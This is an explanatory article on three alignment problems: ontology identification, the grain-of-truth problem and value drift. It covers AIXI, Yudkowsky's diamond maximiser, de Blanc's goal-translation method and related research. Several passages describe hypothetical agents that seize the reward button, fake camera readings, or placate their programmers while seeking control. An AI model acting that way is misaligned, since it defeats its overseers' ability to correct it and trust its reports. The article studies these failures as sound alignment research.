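# Ontology Identification, the Grain-of-Truth Problem and Value Drift in AI Alignment

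## World models, goals and the three ways they can come apart

Ontology identification, the grain-of-truth problem and value drift are three theoretical problems in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial agents do what their designers intend. Each concerns the fit between an agent's goal, its model of the world and the world itself. In ontology identification, the goal may refer to the wrong things in the model; in the grain-of-truth problem, the model may leave out the real world or the other agents in it; and in value drift, the goal may change over time. Researchers have mostly framed these problems for an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to possible worlds and picks the action with the best expected result.

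### Beliefs, evidence and choice

Such an agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, and a prior, the probabilities it gives them before it sees any evidence. When a piece of evidence *e* arrives, Bayes' rule revises the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if *h* is true, and P(e) is its average probability across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Probability shifts toward the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely.

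A sorting machine must classify each clear stone on its belt as diamond or glass. One stone in five is diamond, so the machine's prior is 0.2 for diamond and 0.8 for glass. A probe measures how fast the stone conducts heat, and it beeps in 95% of tests on diamond and 10% of tests on glass. When the probe beeps, diamond has weight 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and glass has weight 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. These sum to 0.27, which is P(e), the probability of a beep, so the probability of diamond rises to 0.19 / 0.27, or about 0.704.

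To choose an action, the machine also needs a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose mounting the stone in a drill is worth 10 if the stone is diamond and −15 if it is glass, because the drill breaks, while throwing the stone away is worth 0. Before the test, mounting it had an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10, so the machine would have thrown it away. After the beep, the expected utility is 0.704 × 10 − 0.296 × 15, or about 2.6, so the machine mounts it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still uses expected utility as the standard of rational play.

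Most agents of interest act many times. For such an agent, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to what the agent will see next, given everything it has done and seen so far. The agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for how to act after every possible history. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility given the prior and the evidence. It may include actions that are useful only for the information they provide, such as a second test with the probe.

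Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that the agent already holds. Moissanite, a crystal of silicon carbide, conducts heat so well that simple thermal probes mistake it for diamond. If the machine's prior gives moissanite a probability of 0, no test can raise it, because each update multiplies by that 0. After three beeps in a row from a piece of moissanite, the machine would be 99.5% certain that it was holding a diamond.

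### AIXI

The standard idealised agent in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It follows the recipe above with an enormous hypothesis class: every environment that a computer program could generate. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and gets back an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step *k*, when its last step will be *m*, as follows:

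$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and each program *q* is a hypothesis about the environment. A program ℓ(q) bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. The last sum includes only programs that, given AIXI's actions, output exactly the specified observations and rewards. This excludes any program that fails to reproduce the history so far, as Bayes' rule does when hypotheses make definite predictions. The square bracket adds up future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima to its left average over what the environment might do at each step and pick AIXI's best action.

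Hutter was extending the work of Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 had set out the simpler problem of an agent that only watches a stream of bits and predicts the next one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, value both constructions because each specifies which worlds are possible, how probable they are and how to score an agent, and without these it is unclear what problem a learning agent is supposed to solve. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. The environments it considers are all computable, so AIXI is in a sense larger than any of them.

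### Goals about readings and goals about things

AIXI's utility is the sum of the rewards it receives through an input channel. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out a technical advantage of this approach. Even if an agent replaces its whole theory of physics, the set of possible input sequences stays the same, so a goal stated in terms of inputs never needs restating. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

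Demski and Garrabrant give the usual example, in which programmers press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. Pleasing the programmers earns reward, but seizing the button earns more, so a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would seize it. This is called wireheading. Replacing the button with a camera does not solve the problem, because an agent that scores well whenever its webcam shows diamonds can do very well by putting photographs of diamonds in front of it.

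The alternative is a utility function that takes states of the world as its input. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates it with its current utility function. A plan to tamper with the camera then scores badly, because the predicted outcome contains a doctored camera and no more diamonds than before. Demski and Garrabrant take the idea from work by Daniel Dewey in 2011 and observe that it removes the incentive to wirehead, which persists in reward maximisers despite repeated patches. They add that somebody still has to specify the utility function. The agent's model must also represent diamonds in a form that the utility function can find, whereas a goal about readings only requires a model that predicts readings.

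### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI acts on its world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he doesn't need to think about himself because nothing in the game can reach his brain.

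Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, as any robot or computer program does. No fixed boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else, and her own decision is part of the world she is reasoning about. She is also much smaller than that world. A fully detailed model of it would have to include one of herself, which alone would be as big as she is. Because she is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, she can alter herself or build something cleverer to carry on her work. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had already described part of this problem in a report introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). He wrote that an embedded agent must use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it, and then achieve goals there.

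Demski and Garrabrant allow that Emmy, despite being small, might know the true laws of physics and the universe's initial state, but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. She would still not know the hypothesis in the Bayesian sense, because Bayes' rule requires P(e|h), which an agent cannot calculate without working out what *h* implies.

### The diamond maker

Much of the discussion uses one imaginary agent, whose task is to convert as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, the website founded by MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that the example uses diamond because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This avoids the separate difficulty of specifying complicated human values.

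In computer science, an ontology is the kinds of objects, states and relations that a world model uses. Programmers may state a goal about diamond in terms of atoms and bonds, while the agent's model may use quantum fields, or may be a learned program whose variables nobody has labelled. Someone then has to connect the word "diamond" to that model. Ontology identification is the problem of making the goal refer to the intended things whatever form the model takes. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to locate the goal's ontology in a model that already exists. The LessWrong tutorial *Ontology identification* emphasizes goals that must survive when the agent's representation of the world shifts in ways its developers did not foresee. De Blanc calls such a shift an ontological crisis when it leaves the old goal without a clear meaning. Arbital calls the repair utility rebinding, which means restating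 the utility function in the new model's terms so that it still picks out the same things.

Even a goal that refers correctly is of little use if the agent is wrong about which world it is in. Realizability is the condition that the agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability. When it fails, the hypothesis class is misspecified, as the sorting machine's was for moissanite. Other agents add a further condition. If two diamond makers compete for the same carbon, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other's move depends on its own expectations. Each has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other actually does. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably rich set of beliefs under which this holds while every agent plays its own Bayes-optimal policy. Demski and Garrabrant treat "grain of truth" as the game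 theorists' term for realizability, but they also explain why it helps to distinguish the two. Realizability may be unrealistic for a single learner, but one can usually assume it without contradiction. In a game, the assumption may contradict itself, since two rock-paper-scissors players cannot both predict each other well enough to win.

An agent that makes diamonds now may be pursuing something else in ten years. Value drift is a change in what an agent or its successors pursue that departs from a stated standard, such as the original goal or the designers' intention. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent that it builds or helps to train. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for an embedded agent, keeping its own goals stable and building a successor that shares them are much the same task, because its future self is just another part of the environment. The Alignment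 Forum's *Value Drift* entry also applies the term to people, whose values shift with experience and outside influence. Goal drift is the narrower case of an agent that departs from its assigned goal within a single run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies it in AI systems that work for long periods without supervision.

These failures can look alike from outside, but they need different repairs. Suppose an agent built to make diamonds makes moissanite instead. The term "diamond" in its utility function may have become attached to a category in its world model that covers both crystals. Or the utility function may have been sound, but no hypothesis in the agent's class included moissanite, and the agent was nearly certain it had made diamonds. Or the agent may have classified the moissanite correctly and made it anyway because its goal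 had changed.

### Where the names come from

"Grain of truth" is the oldest of the three names and comes from economics. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeatedly play the same game. Each knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its private beliefs about the others. In the published abstract, those beliefs must be "compatible with the true strategies chosen"; the phrase "contain a grain of truth" appears in the working-paper version. Under that condition, the players learn to predict one another accurately and reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. According to Wyeth and colleagues, MIRI's researchers and their collaborators took up the problem in the mid-2010s, replacing the economic players with agents descended from AIXI.

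De Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" in his 2011 paper, written at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits him with first defining the problem. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda uses "ontology identification" as the title of a formal open problem. MIRI announced the agenda, under an earlier title, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* in December 2014.

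The vocabulary of drift predates MIRI's agenda and has no single source. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) used "goal drift" as shorthand for the question of whether an AI's goals survive repeated self-modification. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes an essay by Yudkowsky that uses the term "value drift". He imagines an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, so its values may shift, and later becomes able to modify itself with guarantees, which permanently fixes whatever values it has by then.

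## What ontology identification is and why a written goal can fail

The diamond maker needs a procedure that takes the agent's prediction of the future and returns an amount of diamond. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why programmers may be unable to write that procedure. The first is unknown substrate, which means they may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus contains six protons and a proton contains quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. The second is unknown representation, which means that even if the programmers know all of physics, they may not know how the agent's model encodes a diamond.

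Either difficulty can arise alone. A physicist with a final theory might still be unable to find carbon among the numbers inside a learned model, and programmers who can read every line of a model may discover that they defined carbon using false physics. The difficulties also compound. Soares and Fallenstein observe that locating atoms is harder in a program that models quantum physics than in one that models atoms. They leave open which types of world model make locating them possible.

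### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could, if somebody ran it on an impossibly large computer. He counts as carbon any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. In symbols:

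$$U(\text{history})=\sum_{c}\int \mathbf{1}\big[c\text{ has bonds to exactly four carbon atoms at time }\tau\big]\,d\tau$$

The sum runs over every carbon atom *c*, and τ is the time measured by a clock travelling with that atom. The bracketed term equals 1 while the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a diamond that lasts two years counts twice as much as one that lasts a year. Yudkowsky leaves the exact meaning of a bond to the reader. Any precise definition will do, as long as whatever scores highest under it is recognisable as diamond.

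Nobody can write the program even for a goal as simple as making diamonds, although the imagined computer has no practical limits. The complexity of human values therefore cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. Yudkowsky simplifies the problem further with an "unreflective" maximiser, which runs outside the world it acts on, as AIXI does, and never meets agents that predict its choices. He thinks it plausible that ontology identification is then the main difficulty left. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the page that he doubted making diamonds was much easier than the task people really care about.

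### Why nobody can read a diamond count off AIXI's programs

The natural starting point is AIXI with its reward replaced by a count of diamonds. Yudkowsky's Arbital article uses a finite version, AIXI-tl, whose hypotheses are all the programs shorter than *l* bits that run for less than *t* steps. The designers know what each program's input and output mean because they connected them to a motor and a webcam, but everything in between is unlabeled working memory.

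Suppose three programs predict the webcam's output equally well. One stores the position of every atom. A second stores the density and hardness of each small block of matter, and works out atoms only when a microscope comes into view. The third stores a compressed code that nobody can interpret. A routine that counts carbon atoms in the first program would return nonsense on the other two. Because AIXI-tl averages over all of them, it would need a routine that works on every program that might predict well.

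In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a program might predict the webcam by simulating a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves, and then giving that civilisation a reason to forecast the next bit. To extract a diamond count, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, interpret its thoughts and locate a concept resembling diamond. This would work only if the civilisation had already estimated how much diamond exists in AIXI's world.

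Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, reaches the same obstacle by asking how an outside judge could score an agent. The judge has a program and a record of actions and observations, while the goal is defined in terms of atoms. Soares thinks any detailed model of a world containing diamonds must have some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, and the judge needs a reliable way to find it.

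If the programmers settled for rewarding pictures of diamonds, the agent could fake the pictures. Soares explains that better cameras would not solve this, because an agent that maximises readings achieves the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the readings, and designers can rarely guarantee that it is. He cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an automated search had to design an oscillating circuit, but instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. Punishing the agent for trying to tamper with the camera may work for a while, but a capable agent would then placate its programmers and keep looking for a way to take control.

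### An agent that believes only in classical atoms

If arbitrary programs are unreadable, the designers can restrict the agent to hypotheses in a format they understand. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, as in 1900, and calls their agent AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Every simulated atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four type-6 atoms. This design removes the problem of unknown representation and leaves only the problem of unknown substrate.

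A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted data, so AIXI-atomic can update on its real readings as AIXI does. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected number of diamonds.

Yudkowsky makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the simulations contain extra rules that reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far. These rules are needed because classical physics gets even some ordinary phenomena wrong. It implies, for instance, that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The second assumption is that the agent knows where its own computer sits in each universe.

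Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of the universes it can consider has nuclei in it, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. According to Yudkowsky, the simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates our physics and controls what the webcam shows.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a strange hypothesis would become the more probable one. Suppose the ordinary atomic universe needs one more bit of description to match each surprising reading, while the giant computer and its quantum program add a fixed 100,000 bits, however many readings there are. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability. After 100,020 surprising readings, the ordinary universe's description is 20 bits longer, so the giant computer is 2^20, or about a million,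 times as probable.

The utility function still counts type-6 atoms, which exist only in the outer universe that houses the computer. What we call diamonds are patterns in that computer's memory, so the function gives them no value. The agent therefore chooses its actions for their effect on diamond outside the simulation. Yudkowsky does not predict what the agent would do, but it has no reason to make diamonds here.

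People might at least notice an agent that behaved this oddly. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on how goals carry over to new world models. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the crisis scrambles the utility function so thoroughly that the agent cannot influence the function's value. He rated it highest if the crisis adds a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change.

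### Disbelief and indifference

AIXI-atomic gives no probability to universes without fundamental carbon. Yudkowsky points out that it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in such universes and does not care what happens in them. The reason is visible in the formula for expected utility. Let *F* be the hypotheses in which carbon atoms are fundamental and *Q* the hypotheses in which they are not. The expected utility of a plan *a* is

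$$EU(a)=\sum_{h\in F}P(h)\,U(h,a)+\sum_{h\in Q}P(h)\,U(h,a)$$

For the disbelieving agent, the right-hand sum is zero because every P(h) in it is zero. The indifferent agent may give *Q* nearly all its probability, but the hypotheses in *Q* contain no type-6 atoms, so its utility function returns the same number *k* whatever the agent does. Its right-hand sum is therefore *k* times the total probability of *Q*, which is the same for every plan and cannot affect the choice. If the two agents assign the same relative probabilities to the hypotheses in *F*, they choose the same plans.

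Suppose the indifferent agent is 99.9999% sure of quantum physics, and *k* is 0. One plan would yield 100 diamonds if carbon were fundamental, and another would yield 40. The indifferent agent computes expected utilities of 0.0001 and 0.00004, while the disbelieving agent computes 100 and 40. Both agents choose the first plan, even if the second would fill our universe with diamond.

So adding the true physics to the hypothesis class would not be enough to repair AIXI-atomic. The indifferent agent already has the right theory and is almost certain of it, but it has no rule for recognising diamond when the theory does not include carbon as a basic object. Yudkowsky sees something similar in people who learn that everything consists of atoms and despair of finding love or free will. Their desires attach to the mind's built-in way of representing other people, and a description in terms of atoms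 does not trigger those desires.

### Neighbouring problems

Symbol grounding, an older problem in cognitive science, is the question of how an internal symbol comes to mean anything. An agent could have solved this problem for diamond. It might have an internal category that tracks diamonds perfectly and use it to predict which stones will scratch glass. Its utility function could still refer to a different category, and the programmers might not know which one to choose. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post that lists variants of this difficulty, separates ontology mismatch from the task of working out what people value. Even a perfect statement of human values might use terms that the agent's model doesn't contain.

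Reward tampering means interfering with the signal that measures how well an agent is doing. AIXI-atomic has no reward signal to tamper with, but it still fails. Protecting a camera or a reward button does not make a goal refer to diamonds.

An ontological crisis happens when an agent adopts a new model. De Blanc describes an agent that must keep a region at a fixed temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model that does not include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. Ontology identification also covers models that never change but that nobody could read in the first place.

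An ontological crisis can happen without new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry, and would rarely simulate anything in full detail. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects such an agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks. Any such change can break a utility function that depends on the old representation.

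### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Suppose the agent does discover nuclei, and somebody has told it to treat "carbon" as whatever its old carbon atoms turned out to be. Most of them have six neutrons, but a few have eight and are called carbon-14. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, so a crystal of carbon-14 counts, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. A chemist might include carbon-14 because it forms the same chemical bonds, while someone who wanted stones that last might exclude it because it slowly decays into nitrogen. More measurements would not settle which of them is right.

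The chimpanzee is Arbital's more serious example. People who think of minds as indivisible sort everything they meet into persons and non-persons. Once they see that minds have parts, they find that a chimpanzee has some of them. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language. In Yudkowsky's example, all these facts are beyond dispute, but whether to care about a chimpanzee as one cares about a person is still an open question. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain parts answers that question, perhaps without noticing. Redrawing the boundary of a category that matters is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one.

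This makes a fully general solution seem very hard, since it would have to extend people's values to cases they have never considered. In episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Armstrong treats growth in capability as a change of world model and says that after an extreme change, it may not be clear what to do. One worry in the LessWrong discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* is that no method could extend human concepts correctly from limited data without already understanding human values. One participant replies that people learn each other's concepts from a few examples and can tell when someone else has understood.

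It may be possible to set the moral part aside. Yudkowsky suggests first looking for a method that covers at least carbon-12 and flags doubtful cases for a human to decide. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a similar distinction in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a diamond in a guarded vault. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. It is less clear that a theft has occurred if someone replaces its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years. They want a method that handles the clear case but do not require it to settle the unclear one.

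### The argument against written goals

The examples support an argument with four premises:

1. People want certain things to happen in the world, so the agent's utility function has to evaluate states of its world model and not its readings alone.
2. A hand-written utility function can do this only if something connects its terms to the terms of the model.
3. A capable agent will have, or will later adopt, a model whose terms its programmers did not choose and cannot foresee.
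4. Nobody has a general method for making the connection in such a model, and accurate beliefs do not supply one.

It follows that programmers cannot rely on a hand-written goal to keep referring to what they meant.

The camera examples support the demand for goals about the world, and the indifferent agent shows why accurate beliefs are not enough. The prediction about unforeseeable models is easier to dispute, because designers could keep the model fixed. De Blanc replies that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Pärnpuu reported in 2016 that ontology identification was not yet a practical problem, because programmers could step in by hand whenever a representation needed to change. Yudkowsky also says that programmers might handle the problem case by case if they can read the updates to a model quickly enough, or if most updates leave certain levels of the model unchanged.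 He lists it among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice.

Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no candidate for a general utility-rebinding formula. De Blanc had already proposed a procedure for translating goals between small models with finitely many states, but he called it ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large models.

### Christiano's objection

In comments on the Arbital article, Christiano agrees that hand-written goals are a dead end, but objects that everyone else agrees too. Because the diamond task looks so easy, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. He calls the resulting difficulty "an artifact of the toy example". Serious proposals specify goals indirectly, by defining what the agent should do in terms of its perceptions. An agent might learn what "programmer" refers to by observing how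 people use the word. If its model of physics later changes, it can apply the same learning procedure to the new model. Christiano thinks it more likely that its beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics change.

Six months later he still considered this a serious concern, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. When he pressed MIRI's researchers, they gave him a subtler justification, but he knew of no public text that spelled it out. He did accept that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

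Yudkowsky's article offers a partial reply. An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but the instruction to ask them must itself identify them. If the instruction describes them as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent's model now contains only quantum fields, the agent may find nobody to ask, and the safeguard would then fail for the same reason as the goal.

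Christiano could answer that no sensible design would describe programmers in terms of carbon atoms. A design could instead define them as whoever types at a certain keyboard in front of a certain webcam, but that is again a goal about readings, and the agent could meet it by taking over the keyboard. If the definition has to still work after someone installs a new webcam, it must refer to the people behind the readings, and the agent has to find those people in its model. Yudkowsky mentions both problems in his notes on resolving ambiguity.

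Learning from perceptions does not clearly avoid this problem. A system can identify the programmers again after its model of physics changes only if it learned the right concept the first time. Footage labeled "programmer present" could teach it that the label means a person is in the room, or equally well that the label means the footage looks like a person in a room. These interpretations give different answers only when the footage is misleading, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

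The objection is right about hand-written definitions, and Yudkowsky draws the same practical lesson from the diamond maximiser. But the objection is a better answer to the problem of unknown substrate than to the problem of unknown representation. An agent that has learned what people mean by "diamond" may well keep applying the concept under a new physics, as chemists did when they learned about nuclei. Its designers would still need evidence that it had learned that concept and that its goal was defined in terms of it.

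Christiano and colleagues later worked on this second difficulty, in research published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They want a trained network to report whether the diamond is still in the vault, and they worry that it will learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and his co-authors credit MIRI's researchers with a much earlier interest in the problem.

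## Translating a goal into a new world model

Maps between world models are easiest to study when both models are small enough to write out in full, and de Blanc took this approach in 2011. In his scheme, programmers define a utility function on one model they understand, and a procedure translates it to every other model the agent might adopt. If they run the procedure before switching the agent on, its goal has a meaning under every hypothesis it considers. AIXI-atomic had no such procedure for worlds where carbon is not fundamental.

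### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A model with *n* states has an *n* × *n* table *T* of transition probabilities for each action *x*, and a single table *A* of output probabilities. Each column of *T* lists the probabilities of moving from one current state to each possible next state, and each column of *A* lists the probabilities of each reading in one current state.

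The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The utility function *U* gives a number to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that runs in the other direction, from new states to old ones, so that the agent can evaluate a new state by finding its old counterpart. The counterpart may be uncertain, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility function, written U∘φ, averages the old utilities:

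$$(U\circ\varphi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\varphi_{ij}$$

Here φ_ij is the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*.

Both models describe the same world, so de Blanc expects them to be similar. He wants φ to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves all the structure. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the old transition table and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The sensor readings should agree too, so A₀∘φ should approximate A₁. The same must hold in the opposite direction.

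De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it becomes large when *q* gives a low probability to something that *p* makes likely. For two tables, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises the total:

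$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

The two output terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words rather than the formula printed in his paper, which multiplies each term by an extra matrix of the wrong size.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays put. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for the last cell and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

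A hill-climbing program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total error. It stopped at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave the following φ, in which each row lists the probabilities that one new cell corresponds to each of the old ones:

| New cell | Old left end | Old second cell | Old third cell | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
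| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one. The new second cell maps to the old second cell, and the new fourth cell to the old third. The new middle cell has no clear counterpart, so φ splits it about evenly between the two old interior cells. The goal uses only the last column of φ, which is 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

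A goal about an interior cell would translate less clearly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four cells. Its translated utility would be 1 in the new fourth cell and 0.496 in the new middle cell. The programmers might have meant "third from the left", which is now the middle cell, or "next to the right end", which is now the fourth. Nothing in the two models could settle which they meant.

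The two models also match less closely than the preserved goal suggests. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle cell always arrives in the fourth. Running the same move through the old model with de Blanc's numbers gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc's remark that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it is true at the ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of just 0.276.

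De Blanc notes that his method does not cover changes to the agent's sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also wonders whether to keep separating uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state within a model, or to use one large model in which programmers assign utilities to some states and the agent generalises to the rest. Pärnpuu doubts that any single procedure will do. The corridor example involves a change in level of detail, but a goal can also need reinterpreting because the context has changed, as when an agent uses a pointing gesture in a culture where it is an insult.

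### A perfect fit with the goal reversed

A translation can score perfectly on de Blanc's criterion without preserving the goal. In an invented example, a sealed box is empty, holds a diamond (state B) or holds glass (state C). The action "cycle" fills an empty box with diamond or glass, with equal probability, and empties a full one. The action "wait" changes nothing. The sensor shows only whether the box is empty or full. The agent's utility is 1 in state B and 0 otherwise.

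Suppose the agent relearns the same model from scratch, with unlabelled states that an outsider could call empty, B′ and C′. The correct map, which sends B′ to B and C′ to C, has a total error of zero. So does the swapped map, which sends B′ to C and C′ to B, because an empty box still leads to each full state half the time, both full states still lead back to empty, and the sensor still reads both as full. Under the swapped map, the translated goal gives 1 to the box with glass and 0 to the box with the diamond.

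If the builders now put a diamond in the box and tell the agent, an agent with the correct translation will wait forever, while an agent with the swapped translation will throw the diamond out and try to get glass.

A better search would not help, because the error is already as low as it can go. More sensor readings would not help either, since B and C lead to the same readings whatever the agent does. De Blanc's first requirement is that φ depend only on the structure of the models, not on how the states are labelled. This is reasonable when the new model has no meaningful labels, but here only the label distinguished the diamond from the glass.

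Realistic models have far more structure and few exact symmetries. If the agent could scratch the contents of the box and see the result, the swapped map would no longer fit. But if the sensor gave only a faint clue, the swap would add only a little error, and a search that stops at local optima, as de Blanc's did, might still settle on the swapped map.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies maps between models of this general kind and finds a related obstacle. Many different models can produce exactly the same behaviour, and ideally they would all reduce to a common core. Cifuentes proves that for some simple behaviours, no model that produces the behaviour can serve as that core, even if the maps may make any error short of the maximum at each step.

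Translating a goal becomes less ambiguous if one allows only models whose hidden state carries no information about the future beyond what past actions and readings already provide. All such models of a given behaviour reduce to a single smallest one. Cifuentes shows that this remains approximately true for models that behave slightly differently, if their predictions stay close after every possible history and the states of the smallest model are distinct enough. For the sealed box, however, the smallest model has only two states, empty and full. The translation is unambiguous because this model does not distinguish diamond from glass.

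### Descriptions in place of labels

Programmers could supply the missing label as a description, which the agent matches to its model after learning it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed this to keep agents from tampering with their own observations. His agent infers a model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's states. Nobody knows the model's variables in advance, so the utility function starts as a set of specifications, which might include text, images or mathematical descriptions.

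In Hibbard's main example, the world has three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, with a 1% chance of being flipped. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it can overwrite its own readings. It gets utility 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed".

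During training, the two readings run through a repeating sequence of seven combinations, which two true-or-false variables could not produce alone. When the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually continues from where it would have been without the interruption, so something other than the readings must determine the position in the sequence. The shortest model that explains this has three variables, and a program that tried 1,458 candidates of that length found only the true rules. The description then matches one variable, the model's version of *r*. It also gives the agent a reason to leave its sensors alone, because overwriting them would hide *s* and *v*, and the random flips would then make its guesses about *r* worse. Without random flips, the agent would no longer have that reason once it had learned the model.

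The description works only if the learned model has exactly one unobserved variable, and Hibbard acknowledges that it might have none or several. Sometimes nothing matches a goal's description because the thing described does not exist. Pärnpuu calls such goals warrantless and gives the example of an agent that must find the sister of someone who has none.

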